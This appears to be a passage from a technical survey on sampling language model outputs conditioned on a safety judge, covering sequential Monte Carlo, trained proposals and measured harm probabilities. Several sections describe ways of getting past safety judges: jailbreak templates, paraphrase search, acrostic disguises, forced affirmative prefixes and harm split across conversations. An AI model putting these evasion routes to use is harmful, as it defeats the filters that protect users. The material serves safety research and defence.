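Madhow and colleagues tested the method on diffusion models. One test used points in a plane, and about one in 1,000 of the base model's outputs fell in the rewarded region. Learned baselines needed 5.5 times as many model queries as unguided sampling, and a fixed M needed 69 times as many. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter text model LLaDA had to write three sentences beginning with A, B and C, and earned a third of a point for each correct letter.

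| Method | Average reward | Queries relative to unguided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best of 2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Fixed M | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned baseline | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The last two rows use the strongest guidance tested. The learned baseline reached about the same reward as the fixed M with an eighth of the queries. The theory also covers models that generate text from left to right. It assumes bounded rewards, so it applies to soft killing but not to an absolute ban.

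A better choice of M reduces the compute needed for sampling but doesn't make ĥ more accurate. If ĥ overestimates the chance of survival after A, even a perfect acceptance procedure picks A too often. In the test with points in a plane, sampling with either the learned baselines or the fixed M missed the ideal distribution for this reason.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Correcting ĥ itself takes a comparison between texts. In sequential Monte Carlo, a program writes K partial texts, called particles, side by side. It extends each prefix s with a token v from a proposal distribution g(v|s), which can be the base model or a guided sampler. It then gives the particle the weight

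w = [p(v|s) / g(v|s)] × [ĥ(sv) / ĥ(s)].

Next it draws K particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights, so it tends to copy particles with large weights and drop those with small ones. The program repeats these steps until every text is finished. At the last step it uses the judge's verdict instead of ĥ, so a harmful text has weight zero. It then returns one of the texts at random.

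At each length, the program's target distribution gives a prefix s probability proportional to p(s)ĥ(s). Adding v multiplies this by p(v|s)ĥ(sv)/ĥ(s), but the program draws v with probability g(v|s), so the weight is the first quantity divided by the second. Along a complete safe text, the intermediate estimates cancel and the weights multiply to p(y)/[g(y)ĥ(prompt)]. Errors in the intermediate estimates therefore don't change the distribution that the method approaches as K grows. They only make the weights more uneven, so the method needs more particles.

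If the proposal is the approximate safe sampler, which picks v in proportion to p(v|s)ĥ(sv), the weight simplifies to

w = Σᵤ p(u|s) ĥ(su) / ĥ(s).

This weight doesn't depend on the token drawn, and its logarithm is the mismatch in the backward recursion, which developers can use to test a predictor. When h is exact, the sum equals h(s), so every weight is 1, resampling is unnecessary, and a single particle is enough. With the base model as the proposal, the weights vary even if h is exact. In the two-token example, they are 0.1/0.44 = 0.23 for A and 0.95/0.44 = 2.16 for B.

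To see the correction at work, suppose that ĥ is 0.2 after A instead of 0.1, and is otherwise correct. The guided sampler picks A with probability 0.24 instead of 0.136. At the second token, the judge's verdicts show that only a tenth of the endings after A are safe, so particles that began with A get a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while those that began with B get a weight of 1. The returned text then begins with A this often:

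| Particles | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.179 |
| 4 | 0.155 |
| 16 | 0.141 |
| Infinitely many | 0.136 |

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) brought this version of the method to language models. Statisticians call ĥ a twist function in this role, and had used twisted samplers for other problems since at least 2010. Earlier work on language models looked only a few tokens ahead, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained a network to estimate how the finished text would score. Training raises the network's output on prefixes of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the network currently makes too common.

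As *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, the best twist function is generally too hard to compute, but developers can design a twist function by hand or learn one without changing the target. Resampling adds noise because it may drop a good particle by chance. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) therefore describes a method that resamples only when the effective sample size is too low. The effective sample size is 1/ΣW², where the W's are the particle weights scaled to sum to one. Four particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4, which falls to 1 if one particle carries all the weight.

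Each run also gives an estimate of h(prompt), which is ĥ(prompt) multiplied by the average weight at each step. This estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, but the returned text follows the target only approximately. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) makes the same distinction. Zhao and colleagues use such estimates to check the sampler. The logarithm of the estimate averages at most ln h(prompt) over ordinary runs, and at least ln h(prompt) over runs that include one exact sample from the target. The gap between these averages is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target, in either direction. Developers can get the exact sample by whole-text rejection if safe text is not too rare, so they can measure the distortion on such prompts.

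### How many particles an approximate estimate needs

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for N particles with the base model as the proposal. The total variation distance from the target is at most

H √(C(D + 1)/N),

where H is the number of steps and C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the survival probability. D is the largest chi-squared divergence, at any length, of the target's prefixes from those that ĥ implies, and is zero when ĥ is exact. For 500 tokens with C = 2 and an exact ĥ, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 only with 50 million particles. For 16 blocks with the same C, it takes 51,200.

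The guarantee is pessimistic, but this version of the method can't avoid some growth in the number of particles with length. Golowich and colleagues show that it can need on the order of √H particles even with an exact ĥ, because whether a particle survives resampling depends on the others. They remove the problem by replacing the weights with an acceptance test. The program picks a particle at random, extends it by a token from the base model and keeps the result with probability ĥ(sv)/(ηĥ(s)), where η is large enough to keep this below 1. It repeats this until it has N new particles. An exact ĥ then gives an exact sample with N = 1. If D is 0.0001 at each of 500 steps, 2,500 particles guarantee a distance of at most 0.1.

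They also prove a limit for all methods that choose which particles to keep without looking at later estimates. If the estimate ĥ can be wrong by a constant factor, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as ln H/(4 ln ln H). This expression is below one at H = 500 tokens, so the limit has little bearing on answers of ordinary length.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, express the requirement in terms of the recursion. Let ε be the largest relative mismatch between an estimate and the average estimate one step later, and L the largest factor by which the estimate can rise or fall in one step. With the base model as the proposal, a total variation distance of δ takes at most

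L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles for T steps. For L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Steps | Mismatch per step | Particles that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 0.2% | 63 million |
| 500 tokens | 1% | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16 blocks | 1% | 12,500 |

The mismatch must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/T, or the amount of sampling required will grow exponentially with length. The bound applies only to soft killing, because L is infinite if the judge returns zero.

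Zhu and Lu also prove that any method that only draws from the base model and queries ĥ takes exponential time in the worst case. The running time grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), which is about 6 × 10¹³ for a 10 per cent mismatch over 500 tokens. In these hard cases, the base model almost never writes the desired texts. A program with a yes-or-no judge can ignore ĥ and draw whole texts until one passes, which takes 1/h(prompt) draws on average. If half of the base model's answers are safe, that is two draws, so a poor estimate doesn't have to make exact sampling slow.

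An accurate enough estimate needs no correction. Zhu and Lu prove that the distribution of a single guided text is within a total variation distance of 2Tε of the target, where T is the number of tokens and ε is the mismatch per token. For 500 tokens and a mismatch of 0.01 per cent per token, the distance is at most 0.1.

One proposal between these extremes is to compare complete guided texts one after another, using Metropolis–Hastings. The program keeps a current text and the product W of its weights. It then draws a new guided text and switches to it with probability min(1, W_new/W_current). In the example with the wrong estimate after A, A's share is 0.240 after one text, 0.149 after two and 0.138 after three, so three texts give a more accurate share than 16 particles. In general, the error shrinks by a constant factor per text if the weights are not too uneven. That condition can fail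 badly in practice. Kim and colleagues tried a similar chain on their hard-to-satisfy constraints and found it too slow to use.

Golowich and colleagues tested part of the theory on Qwen3-0.6B, in tasks where they could sample the target directly. With 32 particles, the sampling error was larger when the estimates were worse and when the target was farther from the base model. On a standard mathematics test set, sequential Monte Carlo beat the best of 32 independent answers on most problems. Unlike in the earlier tasks, however, estimates that caused greater distortion of the distribution often gave better results, measured by accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively. A sharpened ĥ might raise the pass rate for harmless text in the same way, so a high pass rate would be poor evidence that the safe answers keep their relative probabilities.

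### A trained proposal with a filter

A better proposal also reduces the number of rejected texts. Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient token-by-token model can match the conditioned distribution in every case. Their method, GUARD, combines an imperfect trained model, r, with whole-text rejection. It draws complete texts from r until the judge accepts one.

Let R be the share of r's texts that the judge accepts, and r′ the distribution of the accepted ones. For a safe text, r′(y) = r(y)/R. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

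KL(q‖r) = KL(q‖r′) − ln R,

where q is the safe sampler's distribution. The left side is what the training minimises. On the right are the distortion that remains after filtering and a measure of the cost, and neither can be negative. Training the model closer to q therefore puts a tighter limit on both.

Suppose that in the two-token example a trained model starts with A 20 per cent of the time and ends safely 80 per cent of the time after A and 99 per cent of the time after B. The judge accepts 95.2 per cent of its texts, so it takes 1.05 draws on average to get an accepted text, compared with 2.27 from the base model. Among the accepted texts, A's share is 0.168 instead of 0.136, a KL divergence of 0.004 nats. Rejecting the harmful texts doesn't restore the original proportions among the safe ones.

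A second acceptance test could restore the correct proportions, because the program can compute the probability of a finished text under both models. The test would keep a safe text y with probability proportional to p(y)/r(y). In this example, that gives exact proportions with 1.09 draws on average. Kim and colleagues tested a related method, quasi-rejection sampling, which also approaches the exact distribution but required more computation than the plain filter.

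They evaluated GUARD on the earlier "amazing" task and on a second task, in which a version of GPT-2 had to write a very positive last sentence for a story with a negative opening. The trained models started from a prompted version of the base model, which produced more acceptable texts early in training. The table compares GUARD with the exact distribution and with filtering the prompted model's texts without training. Higher self-BLEU and semantic similarity mean the texts are less varied.

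| Task and method | Texts accepted | Self-BLEU (five-word sequences) | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": exact | 0.23% | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| "Amazing": GUARD | 41.6% | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| "Amazing": prompt and filter | – | 0.156 | 0.488 |
| Positive ending: exact | 0.5% | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Positive ending: GUARD | 30.6% | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Positive ending: prompt and filter | – | 0.554 | 0.956 |

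GUARD reduced the average number of draws from 435 to 2.4 on the first task and from 200 to 3.3 on the second, and the variety of its texts stayed close to that of the exact distribution. Prompting also raised the acceptance rate, but it put "amazing" near the start of most texts and made the stories turn cheerful too soon. The prompted texts were also much farther from the target in KL divergence than GUARD's.

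### Accuracy, cost and delay

All of these methods can exclude every text that the judge rejects, as long as the judge checks the finished text before the user sees it. They differ in how often they produce each safe text, how much computation they need and how long the user waits.

| Method | Proportions of safe texts | Average cost | Earliest display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text rejection | Exact | 1/h(prompt) texts | After the final verdict |
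| Claim-by-claim rejection | Exact only if earlier claims don't affect the chance of passing | 1/a(s) draws per claim | After each claim |
| Token rejection with learned baselines | Depend on ĥ and the baselines | Often a few draws per token | After each token |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Approach exact as particles increase | K texts | Usually at the end |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Approach exact as texts increase | One text per comparison | At the end |
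| Trained proposal with a filter | Depend on training | 1/R texts | After the final verdict |

Drawing more samples takes more computation but does not always add much delay. GUARD and whole-text rejection both hold back the answer, but with enough parallel hardware each can finish in roughly the time it takes to generate one text. Metropolis–Hastings can also draw its texts in parallel and compare them afterwards, while sequential Monte Carlo has to synchronise its particles whenever it resamples.

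Showing text early is safe only if the judge can't reject it later. Claim-by-claim rejection meets this condition when the judge's approval of a claim is final. If the judge decides only at the end, a token-by-token sampler may reach a point where every ending is harmful, after the user has read the text so far. Sequential Monte Carlo can show part of an answer before the end, because repeated copying often leaves all the particles with the same opening, which later resampling can't change. But the program would still have to withdraw that opening if the judge rejected every particle.

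## When safe text is rare or the judge is wrong

The survival probability at the prompt, h(prompt), determines how far a sampler must depart from the base model (at least −ln h(prompt) nats) and how many texts whole-text rejection must draw. Most values used so far were invented for examples, but several 2026 papers estimate real ones, usually as the probability of harm, 1 − h(prompt).

### Measured probabilities of harm

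Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-trained chat models. For each request, they first took the greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most likely token, and then drew 10,000 random answers. A classifier scored the answers, and those scoring at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

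| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Safe text can be common despite these figures. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each draw, it has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer over 10,000 draws. Its survival probability is 0.9999, so the safe sampler would hardly change the model's answers to it.

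Estimating small probabilities by plain sampling is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the activations of the original model p to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model g, and gave each harmful text y the weight p(y)/g(y). A text that g writes 1,000 times as often as p gets a weight of 1/1,000. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000.

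The estimates vary greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm probability of about one in eight million. For the most harmful paraphrase, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 0.28. An attacker who can try many wordings will therefore tend to find prompts with much lower survival probabilities than those found by testing one wording per request. If 1 per cent of wordings are dangerous, 300 independent tries have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

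Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also use importance sampling, but they retrain the model's weights to make the rare event more common. They considered guiding the search with the exact probability of the event after each prefix, which obeys the same backward recursion as h. They rejected the idea because the value before the first token is the probability they were trying to estimate. They tested the method on events whose probabilities they could check independently, such as particular tokens appearing, rather than on harm. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from a retrained GPT-2 gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is accurate enough when harm is the rare event, because h stays close to 1 despite the error. If safe text were the rare event, the same error would badly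 distort the safe sampler's choice between two tokens.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. They explore the tree of possible answers, starting with the branches that look most harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful texts they find. The total is a lower bound because unexplored branches can only add to it. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, the nonzero bounds ranged from 4 × 10⁻³⁴ for Phi-4, on a request for the ingredients of an explosive, to about 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3.2 3B, on a question about robbing a bank. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful text and gave upper bounds of 0.04 to 0.28 at 95 per cent confidence.

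For a sampler, the upper bound on harm is the more useful of the two because it limits the overhead of conditioning. Lowering it to 0.001 would take about 3,700 sampled texts, none of them harmful. The judge in most of these experiments was only a list of three banned terms. It flagged an answer that called hacking illegal and unethical and then named a common networking package.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* reports much higher probabilities of harm. It follows at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, has a language model judge the resulting openings (at most 256 per prompt), and adds up the probabilities of those judged harmful. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then inside 18 templates designed to bypass safety training. All four models tested refused every request without a template under greedy decoding.

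| Model | Harm probability, plain requests | Harm probability, worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |

These figures describe only how answers begin, since eight tokens are hardly ever long enough to contain instructions, though they can include an offer to give them. Across 540 combinations of request and template per model, the figures' rank correlation with the share of harmful complete answers among 100 samples was between 0.53 and 0.73.

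All of these measurements also depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 unmodified requests 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one flagged answer was 100, 80 or 50 per cent, depending on the judge, and some of the answers inspected were incoherent text that just contained words from the request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT classifier had flagged, most of them responses to deliberate attacks. They rated 1,437 (22 per cent) as harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Angell and colleagues used the same classifier with a stricter cutoff. Even if the classifier then wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer among 10,000 draws when all the answers were safe.

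### When safe continuations almost never appear

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and text as input and write out their reasoning before answering. On adversarial prompts, they sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step at intermediate points in the reasoning and kept the one a safety classifier scored highest. On three models, even the best of 20 stayed below the safety threshold. When they inserted "Wait, think safely" before sampling, two candidates were enough to cross it. They conclude that safe continuations exist but that the models give them almost no probability.

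Their system, SafeThink, checks each reasoning step and inserts the phrase only when a step scores below the threshold. They chose the phrase by asking GPT-4 for short corrections and measuring how often each one led to a safe next step and how much it changed the model's distribution. "Wait, think again", which doesn't mention safety, did not work. On the Hades benchmark, SafeThink reduced the share of successful attacks on the model R1-Onevision from 69.1 to 5.7 per cent. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, was 65.2 per cent without SafeThink and 65.0 per cent with it.

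The evidence that safe continuations have almost no probability is weaker than the evidence that the phrase works. Twenty draws are too few to measure a very small probability, since a step that is safe 14 per cent of the time would be unsafe in all 20 draws about 5 per cent of the time. The finding also concerns single reasoning steps rather than whole answers. Ghosal and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of three answers is harmful, so for 31 per cent of the Hades prompts, all three of R1-Onevision's answers were safe without any defence. The average survival probability across all the Hades prompts must have been at least about 0.31, though it could have been tiny for some of them.

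Where survival really is that low, conditioning picks out the base model's rare safe texts in their original proportions, whereas the phrase changes the model's distribution so that safe reasoning becomes common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 survives, and of every ten survivors, six are garbled, three change the subject and one is a clear refusal. The safe sampler would then produce garbled text 60 per cent of the time, because the judge checks only for harm.

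A chat system that discards unlikely tokens may rule out every safe answer. Then h is zero and the safe sampler is undefined.

### Mixing a refusal into the base model

A simple remedy is to make sure that safe text always has some probability. Before answering, let the program choose a fixed refusal with probability 0.01 and otherwise use the base model. If this mixture becomes the new base model and the judge always accepts the refusal, the survival probability at the prompt is 0.01 + 0.99h, which is never below 0.01. After conditioning, the program gives the added refusal with probability

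0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99h).

The table compares this with another remedy, which draws whole texts from the original model and refuses after 100 rejections. The probability of refusing is (1 − h)¹⁰⁰.

| Survival probability h | Refusals with the mixture | Refusals after 100 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 99% |
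| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies produce almost only refusals when safe text is very rare, and neither takes more than 100 draws on average. On ordinary requests, the limit on draws is clearly better, because the mixture refuses about one harmless question in 100. A smaller mixture weight would reduce these refusals but let through more of the rare, possibly garbled texts. With a weight of 0.0001, refusals make up only half of the output at h = 0.0001, and sampling can take up to 10,000 draws on average.

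The mixture is still a probability distribution over texts, so the theorem applies to it, and a token-by-token sampler can use it without drawing whole texts first. But the refusal helps only from the start of an answer. If an attacker forces the answer to begin with "Sure, here are the steps", the fixed refusal no longer fits, and survival depends on the original model again. The program could mix in a refusal before each of 16 claims, but a weight of 0.01 each time would cut off about 15 per cent of harmless answers.

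### How missed harm grows

All these calculations assume that the judge is right. Let b be the share of the base model's texts that are truly harmful, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags. Among the accepted texts, the harmful share is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

Suppose the judge misses 5 per cent of harmful texts and flags no safe ones. If 30 per cent of the base model's texts are harmful, the judge accepts all the safe texts, which are 70 per cent of the total, and harmful texts amounting to 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5 per cent of the total, so 2.1 per cent of accepted texts are harmful. If 99 per cent are harmful, the judge accepts safe texts amounting to 1 per cent of the total and harmful texts amounting to 4.95 per cent, so 83 per cent of accepted texts are harmful. The safe sampler produces the same shares even with exact values of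 h, because h is the probability that this judge will accept the text.

A system that draws one answer and refuses if the judge rejects it does much better with the same judge:

| Harmful share of the base model's texts | Harmful output, one draw then refuse | Harmful output, conditioned on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 4.95% | 83% |
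| 99.99% | 5.0% | 99.8% |

With a single draw, the chance of returning harmful text can't exceed the judge's miss rate. Conditioning on acceptance removes that limit, because when a prompt has almost no safe continuations, the accepted text is usually harmful text that the judge missed.

A judge that misses harm also undermines both remedies for rare safe text. If the true survival probability is 0.0001, the mixture should refuse 99 per cent of the time. But a judge that misses 5 per cent of harmful texts accepts about 5 per cent of the base model's texts, while the refusal has a weight of only 0.01, so the output is 83 per cent harmful text and 17 per cent refusals. With the same judge, the other remedy, which refuses after 100 rejected draws, produces 99 per cent harmful output.

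Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming. They drew programs until one passed basic tests, then checked it with more thorough ones. Drawing more programs can't change the chance that a passing program is wrong. More of the passing programs were wrong when the model was weaker, so even with unlimited draws, a weak model could not always match one attempt by a strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of wrongly accepted programs on three coding benchmarks. If the miss rate stays constant, the formula implies the same pattern for harm, since a model that writes harmful text more often has more of it accepted.

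Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong programs were penalized. One reason is that each rejection is evidence that the task is difficult. Suppose that 30 per cent of answers are harmful for half of all prompts and 99 per cent are harmful for the other half, and that the judge misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. An answer accepted on the first draw is harmful 8 per cent of the time. After three rejections, the prompt is probably from the 99 per cent group, and an answer accepted on the fourth draw is harmful 63 per cent of the time.

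Whether another draw is worthwhile depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with how good a safe one is. If a refusal counts as zero and 30 per cent of draws are harmful, drawing again is worthwhile as long as a harmful answer is less than 47 times as bad as a safe answer is good. If 99 per cent are harmful, a harmful answer has to be less than about a fifth as bad as a safe one is good, and few developers would accept that valuation.

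### How often judges are wrong

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, provide realistic values for b. They sent four large models 538 risky questions in Chinese and 8,877 disguised versions of them. Depending on the model, 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of the answers to the plain questions were unsafe, compared with 12 to 30 per cent for the disguised ones. When b is 30 per cent, a 5 per cent miss rate gives the 2.1 per cent in the table.

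But the miss rate can rise along with the harmful share. All seven automated judges in the study caught fewer unsafe answers when the disguise was an acrostic, which hides a message in the first characters of lines or words. If a disguise raised the miss rate from 5 to 20 per cent at a harmful share of 30 per cent, 7.9 per cent of accepted answers would be harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on the answers that people had reviewed. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, they were right only slightly more than half the time. One judge, tested on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing its cutoff would not have helped much. The StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged every answer, which made these cases unusually hard and means the study can't show how much harm that classifier misses.

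Combining judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, which the study found they tend to do. One judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 per cent on answers that the other three had all judged wrongly. If two judges each missed 5 per cent of harm independently, together they would miss 0.25 per cent, and the harmful share of accepted texts would fall from 83 to 20 per cent at b = 99 per cent.

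### False alarms on harmless requests

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. Suppose the judge now catches all harm but also flags 5 per cent of safe texts. On ordinary requests, where perhaps one answer in 1,000 is harmful, it correctly rejects 0.1 per cent of all texts and wrongly rejects about 5 per cent, so 98 per cent of the rejected texts are harmless. That share falls to 10 per cent when 30 per cent of answers are harmful, and to 0.05 per cent when 99 per cent are.

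The effect of false alarms depends on where they fall. If they affect 5 per cent of the answers to every request, regardless of content, the safe answers keep their proportions and rejection sampling needs only about 5 per cent more draws. If the judge instead rejects every answer to 5 per cent of requests and none to the rest, its average error rate is the same, but the affected users never get an answer, however often the system tries again. An intermediate case is a judge that flags any mention of a dangerous dose, which would remove the answers that a nurse asking about overdoses needs and leave the vague ones.

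Giving the judge a different policy may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied the boundary they had learned in training, even when their instructions set a different one. A hospital that allowed its chatbot to discuss doses might therefore still get the same false alarms. Raising the cutoff for flagging would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful text through. In Yang and colleagues' tests on disguised questions, no judge had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false alarm rate.

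### Filters outside the model

Better classifiers would reduce both kinds of error but may be unable to eliminate them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if certain cryptographic tools exist, some models have harmful prompts or outputs that no efficient external filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computing time to solve.

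The result covers only filters without access to the model's architecture and weights, so it leaves open whether a judge that reads the model's internal activations, as SingProbe does, would succeed. Ball and colleagues constructed the models specifically for their proof and acknowledge that these models may behave in contrived ways, so the theorem doesn't show that today's chat models are impossible to filter. It does apply to the most common kind of judge, a separate classifier that sees only the text.

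### Harm spread over several conversations

Even a perfect judge of single texts can't detect harm that arises only when several texts are combined. Someone planning a fraud could ask for a polite email in the style of a bank in one conversation, a web form that collects card details in another, and advice on sending bulk mail in a third. If the judge classifies each answer as harmless, every survival probability is 1 and the safe sampler leaves the model's output distribution unchanged.

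Repeated requests pose a simpler version of the problem. If 2.1 per cent of the answers to a request are harmful, someone who asks 50 times in separate conversations has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

In principle, the state could include everything a user has asked, and the judge could assess the whole history. The next state would then depend on the user's messages as well as the model's tokens, but the base model's probabilities don't describe what users will write. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user to estimate harm over several turns of one conversation, but leave this for future work. A simulated user may not behave like a patient attacker, and a real attacker can split the questions between accounts.

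The sampler also controls only the answers. It can't stop a user from combining them, so it can prevent this kind of harm only by withholding harmless information from everyone with a similar history. If one in 1,000 such people went on to commit fraud, the survival probability would be 0.999, and the safe sampler would give nearly all of them, including the fraudster, the same answers as the original model.
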